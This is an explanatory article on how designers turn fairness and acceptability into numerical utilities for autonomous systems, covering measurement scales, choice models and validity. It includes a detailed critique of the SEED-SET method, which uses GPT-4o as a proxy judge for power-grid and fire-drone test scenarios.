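# Measuring fairness and acceptability as numerical utilities in the design of autonomous systems

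## What it means to give fairness or acceptability a number

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones and software that balances a power grid. Commonly, a designer writes a formula that scores the available options, and the system takes the option with the highest score. Money, fuel and travel time are easy to include in a formula because they are already measured in numbers. Fairness and acceptability are harder to include because no instrument measures them and people disagree about them, but a formula that omits them gives them no weight. Designers have therefore tried to get the missing numbers from people, usually by asking them to judge or compare outcomes and then inferring each outcome's *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes people prefer.

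A hypothetical town's grid runs short of power on winter evenings, and its control program can share out the shortage in two ways. The cheaper plan costs $40,000 an evening and leaves one outlying district dark for six hours. The even plan rotates the cuts so that nobody loses power for more than two hours, but it costs $52,000 because it needs hired generators and more switching. Most residents call the even plan fairer. To choose between them, the program needs a single score for each plan. *SEED-SET* (2026), a method for testing autonomous systems on ethical grounds, takes up this kind of problem in one of its case studies, which gives preference scores to power-grid allocations.

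### From opinions to a score

In the first of four steps, the designer chooses *attributes*, the measurable features of an outcome that will enter the formula. Here they might be the cost of the evening and the longest outage that any district suffers. The choice matters because a formula with only these two attributes does not account for whether the district without power is poor or also lost power last week.

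The next step is *elicitation*, any procedure for getting people to express their judgements. Residents might rate each plan from 1 to 5, rank several plans, or choose the fairer of two. The designer then fits a utility to the answers by finding the *weights*, or the amount each attribute counts, that reproduce the judgements as closely as possible. The simplest formula subtracts one point for every $1,000 of cost and *w* points for every hour of the longest outage. The cheap plan scores −40 − 6*w* and the even plan −52 − 2*w*, so the even plan wins whenever *w* is more than 3. The disagreement about justice between neighbourhoods is now about whether shortening the longest outage by an hour is worth more than $3,000.

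People will give different answers, so the last step is *aggregation*, which uses a rule to combine their judgements into one result. If two thirds of the residents have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 10, the even plan wins under averaging, which gives a weight of 4, but the cheap plan wins under a majority vote.

### What kind of number comes out

The conclusions a score can support depend on its type of scale. The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years from 1932, with little progress toward agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that the members were really disagreeing about the word "measurement". He held that anyone who assigns numerals by a consistent rule is measuring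 something, and that the useful question is which changes to the numerals would preserve their meaning.

| Scale | What has meaning | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and relative size of gaps | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
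| Ratio | Order, gaps and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit, but a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50.

If a resident rates the cheap plan 2 and the even plan 4 on a five-point fairness scale, the ratings show that the resident considers the even plan fairer, but perhaps not by how much. Averaging such ratings across residents assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stevens thought this was strictly improper but tolerated it in practice because it often led to fruitful results. Statisticians have since attacked his division of scales into four types. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use the typology ignore both the early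 criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection is a reason not to let the four types dictate which statistics to use. It does less to weaken the underlying point that data don't support a conclusion that reverses when the scale's numbers are replaced with others that represent the responses equally well.

A ranking is enough for choosing between two certain outcomes, but not when the outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker ranks being dry with free hands first, being dry with an umbrella second and being wet last. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility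 of 4, and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the better choice changes even though the ranking is the same. A grid program that plans for tomorrow's unknown demand also chooses between uncertain outcomes, so it needs a utility that measures how much better one outcome is than another.

### Utilities from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such gaps from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and the odds are adjusted until they are indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to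 Cardiff, or 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The method works on anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that the person can compare any two options. *Transitivity* requires that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. *Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. *Independence* requires that a component shared by two lotteries does not affect which one the person prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the person as maximising *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

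Real people violate these axioms. Many prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, leaving a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. This switch, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, violates independence. Completeness is also doubtful when the options differ in kind. The encyclopedia's example is whether anyone must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Judgements of fairness can violate independence too, as when someone is indifferent between two claimants to a prize but thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to either outright.

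Where the axioms hold, the resulting utility is an interval scale, so differences between utilities are meaningful within one person's preferences. For this traveller, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Giving Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which puts Bangkok at 4, would represent the same preferences. A plan with a utility of 0.8 is therefore not "twice as fair" as a plan with 0.4, and a utility of zero does not mean that a plan has no fairness.

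Units of utility also don't carry over from one person to another. Two residents may both place a compromise plan three quarters of the way from the worst plan to the best, and so give it the same utility, even though the worst plan means an evening by candlelight for one and danger for the other, who depends on a medical device at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mistake of equating such numbers to treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving. A designer who rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up has made a moral decision, roughly that everyone's best and worst should count alike. That may be a good decision, but it doesn't follow from their preferences.

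### Utilities from pairwise comparisons

Questions about lotteries are tiring to answer. A *pairwise comparison* shows two options and asks which is better, and with enough answers the percentages alone yield a utility. A common tool is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, suited to ranking chess players or football teams from the results of their matches. As *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (2022) sets it out, each player *i* has a strength *wᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is *wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*). Writing *βᵢ* for the natural logarithm of *wᵢ* turns this into a subtraction:

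ln [ P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ] = *βᵢ* − *βⱼ*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or *logit*, which gives logit models their name. When the players are plans and the matches are residents' choices, each *β* is a *latent utility*, a value that nobody observes and that the analyst infers from those choices.

Suppose the residents compare three plans, where A is the even plan, B is a compromise and C is the cheap plan. They choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, so the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. They choose B over C 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Adding the gaps is the same as multiplying the odds, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for A over C and a utility gap of ln 4.5, or about 1.50. The residents should therefore choose A over C in 4.5 / 5.5 of choices, or about 82 per cent.

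The residents never compared A with C, so the 82 per cent is a prediction the designer can check. If A beats C in only 60 per cent of choices, no three numbers fit all three results. One explanation would be that people judge some pairs of plans by outages and others by cost.

As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every option changes no choice, and SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a piece of choice-modelling software, tells its users that only differences in utility matter. The unit is stranger, because it comes from the noise in people's answers. Imagine that a resident feels a definite difference *d* in fairness between two plans, and that each answer also contains some randomness from haste, mood or a misread question. If the randomness has spread *s* and follows the logistic curve that the model assumes, the chance of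 choosing the plan that seems fairer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*s*))

The percentages determine the ratio *d*/*s* but not *d* itself. Suppose two groups feel the same difference in fairness, *d* = 2, but the second answers twice as noisily, with *s* = 2 instead of 1. The first group would pick the fairer plan 88 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent, giving fitted gaps of 2 and 1. An analyst who treated these gaps as amounts of fairness would report that the second group cares half as much, though its members may only have been in more of a hurry.

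Agreement on trivial differences distorts the number in the opposite direction. If two plans are identical except that one leaves a single street dark for a minute longer, almost everyone will call the other one fairer. At 99 per cent agreement the gap is ln 99 = 4.60, four times the gap between the even plan and the compromise, and at full agreement it is infinite. The score measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. Pooled answers are also ambiguous. A result of 75 per cent might come from residents who each choose A three times in four, or from a town in which three quarters always choose A and one quarter never do. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases, though only the second involves a political conflict.

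The *probit* model uses the normal bell curve instead of the logistic curve. It turns the same percentages into gaps of 0.67 and 0.25 and again predicts that A beats C about 82 per cent of the time.

Noise shrinks the weights on cost and outages by the same factor, so the ratio between them can still be compared across groups. This ratio is the rate at which people trade one for the other, such as $3,000 per hour of outage, and it is usually the safest result to report from a choice model.

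### Whether the score measures fairness

A utility can fit people's answers perfectly and still stand for the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science a vocabulary that social scientists have long used for this problem. A *construct* is an abstract quality, such as fairness or teaching ability, that researchers can measure only through observable signs. An *operationalisation* is the procedure or formula they choose to stand for it. A mismatch between the two can do serious harm, as one of the paper's examples shows. US health systems used models to find the patients who would gain most from extra care, and many of the models used patients' costs to measure their needs. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so their costs were lower for the same level of need. In one such model, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were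 Black. The longest outage in the grid formula is likewise an observable stand-in for an abstract quality.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that much in a year. A changed score isn't always a measurement error, though, because the construct itself may have changed. For example, residents who have just been through a long blackout may sincerely revise their view of the cheap plan. *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link random error to reduced reliability and systematic error to reduced validity.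 Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy, for example, are reliable but not valid.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which a designer supports with several sorts of evidence. *Face validity* is how plausible the scores look. *Content validity* is how well the operationalisation covers everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else, and combines the parts correctly. The grid formula has weak content validity because it leaves out past outages and applies the same *w* to every hour, so the sixth hour without heating counts as no worse than the first. Content validity is hardest to establish for a contested concept, one whose proper meaning competent users dispute. Jacobs and Wallach count fairness as such a concept, and they ask designers at least to state which understanding of it their formula uses.

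Comparing a measure's scores with those of other measures gives further evidence of its validity. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with sound measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if it does not accidentally track a different one. A fairness score that rose and fell with each resident's own electricity bill would probably be measuring self-interest. Agreement with a flawed measure is weak evidence of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues raise this objection to using language models as *proxy evaluators*, which judge in place of the people concerned. Early studies defended the practice by showing that the models' ratings correlate with human ratings, but the human raters often worked from vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

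*Predictive validity* is whether the scores predict facts outside the formula, such as whether plans with low fairness scores draw more complaints. *Hypothesis validity*, which some traditions treat as part of predictive validity, is whether the scores fit what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. For example, schools that relied on teacher scores began teaching to the test. Similarly, a grid operator paid a bonus for keeping the longest outage short could earn it while cutting off the whole town for two hours every evening.

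Many of these failures start before anyone writes a formula. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. Designers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that names the observable signs and how they combine. They then build instruments, such as survey questions, scoring rules and instructions for annotators, which produce the scores. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematise this concept, designers choose particular groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and specify that the occurrences are added up, all before deciding who will count them.

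Separating the definition from the instrument lets *stakeholders* (the people who use, run, pay for or are affected by a system) debate the definition without reading code. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without first defining the concept precisely. For two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, crowdworkers received only a loose definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

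*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) offers a template for the missing definition of fairness. It requires a benefit or harm, the morally decisive factors that justify unequal treatment, and the morally arbitrary factors that do not. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same distribution of benefit, regardless of the arbitrary ones. For the grid, the benefit could be hours of power, medical need could be a decisive factor, and the income of the district could be an arbitrary one. Residents can dispute each of these choices, which is hard to do with a weight of 3. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tries to speed up this step by using AI to help turn broad concepts into structured specifications, and it includes a worksheet for checking their quality.

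### Perceived fairness and fairness

Asking the residents which plan is fairer measures what they think is fair. A bad sample or a leading question can make the survey inaccurate, but even an accurate survey does not establish that the plan is fair. If nine residents in ten were content to leave a small, disliked district in the dark every night, the fitted utility gap in favour of doing so would be ln 9, or about 2.20, even if doing so were unfair.

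Decision theorists mostly take a utility to measure someone's preference, but the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure which outcome is objectively better. The mathematics allows both readings, so readers can't tell from the formula which one its designer intended.

A dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend, shows that a survey cannot settle which standard of fairness to use. An investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Several papers then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, no such system can equalise both the error rates and the probability of reoffending that a rating represents. Jacobs and Wallach see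 the dispute as a disagreement about values that both sides expressed in statistical terms. A poll could establish which standard more people favour, and a court might well want to know, but the court would still have to decide how much weight to give the result and whether defendants should have a larger say than people who will never stand trial.

The two questions are closer for acceptability, because the word covers both what people do accept and what they would be right to accept. When a company reports that the public finds a risk acceptable, it has evidence that people do accept it. Showing that they are right to accept it also requires an argument about how well people understood the risk, who bears it and whether those who bear it could have refused.

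## An ethics test for power grids and drones with a language model as the judge

In March 2026 Anjali Parashar and colleagues at MIT and the defence company Saab published *SEED-SET*, a method for finding ethically revealing test cases for autonomous systems. Software proposes two scenarios, such as two ways of adding batteries to a power grid, and simulates both. A language model, rather than residents, grid operators or firefighters, then chooses the result that better meets a written criterion. A statistical model converts these choices into a latent utility. The paper gives "perceived fairness or acceptability" as examples of what this utility can represent.

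Testers need such a method because they cannot try every configuration. The larger of the paper's two grids has 20 sites where equipment might go, which allows more than a million layouts, not counting the different limits that could be set on each unit.

### From a scenario to a utility

SEED-SET uses two models. An *objective model* predicts the measurable results of a scenario, and a *subjective model* predicts the utility of those results. For the hypothetical town's power cuts, the scenario would be the schedule, the results its cost and longest outage, and the utility a number for how fair those results seem.

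The split reduces the amount of data needed, because a judgement about four results is easier to learn than one about 40 settings. But two scenarios with the same results always get the same utility, even if one cuts power to a hospital and the other to a car park. *SEED-SET* assumes that the designer knows every relevant metric in advance, and acknowledges that an incomplete list can make the tests inaccurate.

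Both models are *Gaussian processes*, which predict a function's value at untried points and attach a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. They assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. If a grid with four new units costs 40 and one with six costs 60, the model will predict something near 50 for five units, with a narrow margin, and will give a much wider margin for fifteen. The computation for exact predictions grows with the cube of the number of observations *n*, so the team used an approximation that summarises the data with *m* representative points and grows with *nm*². With 10,000 observations and 100 representative points, the approximation reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 10,000.

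The simulator supplies the numbers for the objective model, but nothing supplies a utility. The subjective model therefore learns from pairwise comparisons, using a technique that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani described in 2005. If *h* is the unknown utility function and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two sets of results, the chance that the judge prefers *y*₁ is

P = Φ( [*h*(*y*₁) − *h*(*y*₂)] / (√2 *λ*) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in any probit model, and *λ* is the amount of noise in each evaluation. With *λ* = 0.5, a utility gap of 1 means that the judge picks the better option about 92 per cent of the time.

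*SEED-SET* models utility as a function of the metrics, so each answer also shifts the predictions for similar outcomes that nobody has compared. In the Bradley-Terry model, each plan has a separate strength, so a new plan has no score until someone compares it with another. The *SEED-SET* approach requires that the judge has one fixed utility function and that its answers truthfully reflect its preferences. The paper assumes both, but allows for noise in individual answers.

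### Choosing the next test

At each round the software looks for the pair of scenarios with the highest value of

V(*x*) = I(*g*; *y*) + E[ I(*h*; *z*) + *h*(*y*) ]

Here *x* is the proposed pair, *g* is the function from scenarios to results, and *z* is the judge's answer. I is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. E is an average over the results that are possible under the objective model, since nobody has run the simulation yet.

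The term I(*g*; *y*) favours scenarios whose results are hard to predict. The team's online walk-through, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, gives it for each metric as ½ ln(1 + *σ*²/*η*²), where *σ* is the model's uncertainty and *η* is the noise in the observation. The term is 0.35 when the uncertainty equals the noise and 1.15 when the uncertainty is three times the noise. I(*h*; *z*) favours pairs on which the judge's choice is hard to predict, because those choices give the most information for the subjective model. *h*(*y*) is the utility itself, and it steers the search towards results that the judge is likely to prefer.

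The formula adds information to utility, although they have different units. Doubling *λ* and every utility would leave the model's predicted choices unchanged but make the utility term count twice as much in the search. The utility term also has no upper limit, whereas a single either-or answer can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), which describes a related method from the same group, makes the trade-off explicit by putting an adjustable weight on each information term.

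That paper also shows how much the terms matter on a grid task with the same four objectives as SEED-SET's. A search that used only the expected utility finished with a mean score of −1.95 because it settled too early on poor plans. Adding information about preferences raised the score to 5.92. Adding information about outcomes as well gave 5.86, so it didn't help further on this task.

### The power-grid experiment

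In the grid experiment, the software chooses where to install *distributed energy resources*, which are small local units such as batteries and solar inverters. It also sets limits on their reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports voltage without delivering energy. Parashar's team used two standard test networks, one with 5 *buses* and 10 adjustable settings and the other with 30 buses and 40 settings. Buses are the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

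A simulator calculated four metrics for each plan. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to put Priority first and Cost second and to ignore the other two. To grade the search, they also wrote a *check score* by hand, equal to Priority minus half of Cost.

| Metric | What it measures | Role in the prompt | Weight in the check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How even the voltage is across buses | None | 0 |
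| Cost | Price of installing units and supplying reactive power | Secondary | −0.5 |
| Priority | Service to rural or underserved buses | Primary | 1 |
| Resilience | How well voltages stay within safe limits | None | 0 |

The metric called Fairness therefore had no effect on the main test. It also measures fairness narrowly, since voltage can be perfectly even in a town where one district pays for all the batteries. Priority is closer to what most residents would call fairness.

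Engineers who study grids use several other definitions of fairness, none of which is equivalent to even voltage. *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations* (2026) compares rules for sharing out permission to feed power into a network. Suppose that two households could have limits of 10 and 2 kilowatts, 6 and 4, or 4.5 each. A utilitarian rule maximises the total and picks 10 and 2. A minimax rule maximises the smallest share and picks 4.5 each. Proportional fairness in effect maximises the product of the shares and picks 6 and 4. All three belong to one family of formulas with a parameter *α*, set at 0 for the utilitarian rule, 1 for proportional fairness and infinity for minimax. *Group fairness in power systems computation* (De Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the grid capacity available to households with and without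 rooftop solar.

SEED-SET reached higher check scores than the competing methods on both networks. The simplest of these picked plans at random. Another, a single Gaussian process, learned utility directly from the settings without the intermediate metrics. It beat random choice on the small network but could not handle the 40 settings of the large one. Two classifiers from research on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next question to put to a person, failed on both networks. The researchers gave one of these classifiers the check score itself as a guide. They noted that it optimised quickly with a tuning parameter of 0 but reported results for 0.3, so the comparison may understate that classifier's performance.

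On the small network, the team also tried four versions of an older method that learns preferences and runs experiments in separate steps, and SEED-SET finished ahead of all four. In a similar comparison in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the group's newer method again had the highest final score, 7.0, but one version of the older method improved faster at the start and had a better average over the whole run. A tester who can run only a few simulations might reasonably choose that version.

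MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reported that SEED-SET found more than twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines, whereas the paper reports "up to" twice as many. According to the walk-through, "optimal" means in the top tenth by check score. The figure is evidence that SEED-SET searches efficiently for plans with high Priority and low Cost, which is useful if Priority minus half of Cost is what the stakeholders care about.

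The team tested whether the check score matched the language model's preferences. They ran a tournament in which the model compared every pair in a sample of plans, then rated the plans with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players. The ratings followed roughly the same trends as the check score. Since the same model judged the tournament, this shows that the score tracks GPT-4o's preferences under that prompt, but not whether either matches a rural customer's views.

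### A rule that goes in circles

The prompt also includes an instruction to treat two plans as very close, and choose the cheaper one, if they differ in Priority by no more than 0.5. This rule can produce preferences that no utility function represents.

| Plan | Priority | Cost | Check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

A and B differ in Priority by 0.4, so A wins because it costs less. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.8, so C wins on Priority. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The psychologist Amos Tversky analysed this pattern in human choices in 1969. It arises whenever people ignore small differences that can add up to a large one. The check score trades Priority against Cost at a fixed rate, so it never produces such a cycle,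 but on these plans it contradicts the prompt in two of the three comparisons.

Three plans form such a cycle when each step up in Priority is within the threshold, the two steps together exceed it, and cost rises with each step. The cost condition is met, because *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* explains that adding units improves Priority and always costs more. The range of Priority is harder to establish, because *SEED-SET* says it will give formulas for its metrics but defines them only in words. In one place it describes Priority as the share of power delivered to high-priority buses. A share runs from 0 to 1, so values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 are possible.

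The actual range may be wider. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, mean scores on a similar grid task run from about −2 to 7. Fairness and Resilience appear to have a maximum of 1, so they could explain little of that spread unless they had large weights.

A range of less than 0.5 would rule out cycles, but the judge would then always pick the cheaper plan, regardless of the "primary" concern. Cycles would also be impossible if Priority moved only in large jumps, as a simple count of rural installations would. Under the published definition, then, the experiment allows cycles. How often they occurred is unknown. The code might settle the question, but it was still "to be released soon" according to a copy of the *SEED-SET* project page archived in June 2026.

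When the judge's choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the software still runs. The subjective model assumes a fixed utility plus noise, so it treats the contradiction as noise. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, although the judge was certain every time. If the search selects only A against B and B against C, the model ranks A first and C last. If it selects only A against C, the model ranks C first. The learned utility therefore depends partly on which pairs the search selects.

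TrueSkill could not have revealed the problem, because it also gives each plan a single rating. Counting the sets of three plans in which the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A would check for it directly.

Designers can avoid cycles by sorting plans into fixed bands of Priority before comparing costs. With one band below 0.5 and another above it, C beats A and A beats B. However, the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 then outweighs any saving. A fixed exchange rate between Priority and cost avoids this problem, but it lets a large enough saving justify any neglect of rural buses, which a stakeholder who puts Priority first may want to forbid.

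### Fire rescue, where "preferred" means worse

In the second main experiment, a simulated drone flies over a semi-urban area looking for fires. At each building it either keeps exploring or sprays a chemical retardant. The scenario sets the density of trees and the positions of buildings such as a petrol station and a museum. Only nine of the 30 settings the software controls affect the scene. The other 21 are there to make the search harder. The drone follows the same circular path every time.

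The metrics are damage from the chemical, damage from fires left untreated, and a spread factor that rises as buildings get closer together. The prompt tells GPT-4o to prefer the more difficult scenario, the one with more chemical damage and a higher spread factor. The check score is the sum of chemical damage and the spread factor, and excludes fire damage.

In the drone experiment, high utility marks a harmful outcome, because engineers run a stress test to find the conditions under which the drone does most harm. In the grid experiment, high utility instead marked a plan that served rural buses cheaply. A smaller test on route planning also sought out bad cases, such as long routes close to schools and pedestrians. The same symbol therefore stands for desirability in the grid experiment and for difficulty in the other two, and a reader who took it to mean "acceptability" throughout would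 misread the fire results.

The direction also affects what the grid test can find. MIT News suggests that SEED-SET can find power plans that favour richer areas and leave poorer ones exposed to outages. Under the published prompt, the utility term steers the search towards plans with high Priority, which are the least likely to neglect anyone. A tester looking for neglect would have to reverse the criterion, as the team did for the drone.

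SEED-SET again scored highest. With only the two information terms, the search was too inefficient to find the small region of severe scenarios. It did better with only the utility term, and modestly better still with the full formula. The full method also covered more of the scenario space, and the paper's main coverage figure is 1.25 times that of the baselines.

The team then varied the judge. They set its *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, to five values from 0 to 1. They tried two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, in place of GPT-4o. They also had ChatGPT write one prompt with a vaguer task description and another with a vaguer criterion. The standard setup scored 5.23 ± 0.56 over the last ten rounds. The averages were 5.26 ± 0.57 across prompts, 5.37 ± 0.56 across models and 5.40 ± 0.58 across temperatures. The largest difference from the standard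 setup, 0.17, is less than a third of the standard deviation.

*SEED-SET* presents this as support for using language models as proxy evaluators. It is good evidence of reliability under mild changes, but the task was easy. The judge had to identify which of two scenarios had larger values on two named metrics, and even the vaguer criterion named both metrics. All three models also came from one company. The score measures how severe the final scenarios were, so two judges could disagree about many pairs and still lead the search to equally severe scenarios.

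### Four stakeholders and some real travellers

In a harder test of judgement, the researchers asked the model to balance four stakeholders, each with a list of concerns that the researchers had written. The policymaker and the community advocate both cared about Fairness and Priority, the market operator about Cost, and the utility operator about Resilience and Cost. The model had to choose whichever plan was the better compromise. In a second version, the researchers removed Cost from the utility operator's list, and the search moved to plans with higher Priority and higher Cost.

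*SEED-SET* presents the shift as evidence that the method responds to stakeholders' interests. The shift also shows how much the result depends on the lists. Two of the four groups named Cost in the first version, but only one did in the second. If the model gave more weight to concerns that appeared more often, splitting one group into two with the same list would change the result. The prompt tells GPT-4o to strike a fair balance but includes no rule for combining the groups' concerns, so GPT-4o used one that nobody chose or wrote down.

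Only one experiment used data from real people, taken from a textbook dataset on how travellers chose to get between Sydney and Melbourne. The researchers put 12 of the travellers in the prompt as examples and asked the model which of two invented travellers was more likely to prefer flying. They then compared the model's choices with the real data on air travel.

| | Real mean | Mean of the model's picks |
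|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 |
| General cost | 113.6 | 152.7 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Travel time and party size match well. The team also counts income as a match, although the picks' average is about 50 per cent higher. Waiting time is 87 per cent higher, which *SEED-SET* attributes to a simulator that produces long waits too often. If so, the experiment cannot separate the simulator's errors from the judge's. There is also no reason to expect a search for the people most likely to fly to reproduce the average flyer. A cleaner test would have hidden some of the real travellers' choices and counted how many the model predicted correctly, though even that would not show whether anyone found the options fair.

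### Can a language model stand in for the people concerned?

The reasons for using a language model in place of human judges are mostly practical. Parashar told MIT News that a person who has seen hundreds or thousands of scenarios can tire and become inconsistent. Experts also cost money, unbiased ones are hard to find in little-studied fields, and few datasets exist in which people have labelled outcomes as fair or unfair. According to the walk-through, designers can replace the language model with a survey of real people without changing the rest of the software.

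These are real obstacles, but the fatigue argument is weaker for a method whose main selling point is that it needs few answers. SEED-SET starts with ten random comparisons and then adds one per round, selected to be as useful as possible. A panel of 30 residents who answered ten questions each would supply 300 judgements without tiring anyone, though the designer would then have to deal with their disagreements.

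The language model also adds least on the power grid test, where it is easiest to trust. The grid criterion consists of two metrics and a threshold, so a few lines of ordinary code could apply it exactly. A model's judgement is useful when the criterion is too vague to program, as with a fair compromise between four groups. However, there is nothing in the experiments to compare the model's answers with on that task, because nobody asked the groups.

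Research on language models as judges gives some reason to worry about vague criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues review studies of models that rate the quality of text. In one study, the models often replaced the prompt's interpretation of a criterion with their own, and they confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Another found that model judges have built-in biases in how they weight criteria. A grid judge with the same problem might let the evenness of voltage influence its judgment of Priority, despite the instruction to ignore it. The researchers could test for this by changing only the Fairness value in a pair and checking whether the answer changes.

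Chehbouni and colleagues also discuss evidence that agreement between models and people can look better than it is. When human raters are very unsure of their labels, as they often are when a task is subjective and poorly documented, the correlation can be artificially high. Ratings of fairness are likely to have this problem.

More testing does not remove an error in the stand-in. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) analyse searches of the same general kind and prove a limit on their total *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible results added up over all rounds. Part of that limit comes from the gap between what the software treats as desirable and what is actually desirable, and this part grows with every round that the gap remains. The theorem concerns the software's own estimate of regret, but a judge whose preferences differ from the residents' would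 create the same sort of gap. The search would then get steadily better at finding options that match the judge's preferences.

The walk-through lists it as an advantage that language models do not contradict themselves as people do, but the fitted utility gap between two options widens as answers become more consistent. If only 60 per cent of rural customers favoured a plan and a language model standing in for them always picked it, the fitted utilities would rank the plans correctly but badly exaggerate the gap between them.

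The problem is worse when a model stands in for a particular group, because members of a group disagree with each other. Academic peer review is one of the few settings where researchers can compare such proxies with a large record of human decisions. *ReviewerToo* (2025) assigns language models reviewer roles such as theorist, empiricist and teaching-focused reviewer, and studies how their judgements align with human decisions on papers submitted to a 2025 machine-learning conference. Language models that review conference papers tend to give more favourable and less varied ratings than humans do. Community advocates for rural districts leave no comparable record, so a designer has to ask them directly to learn whether a model can represent them.

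According to MIT News, the MIT team still plans to run a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions. That study would test whether the output is useful, but not whether the proxy is accurate. To test accuracy, the team could show rural customers and grid operators some of the pairs that GPT-4o has already judged, without revealing its answers, and compare each group's choices with the model's.

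## Driverless-car dilemmas turned into utility weights

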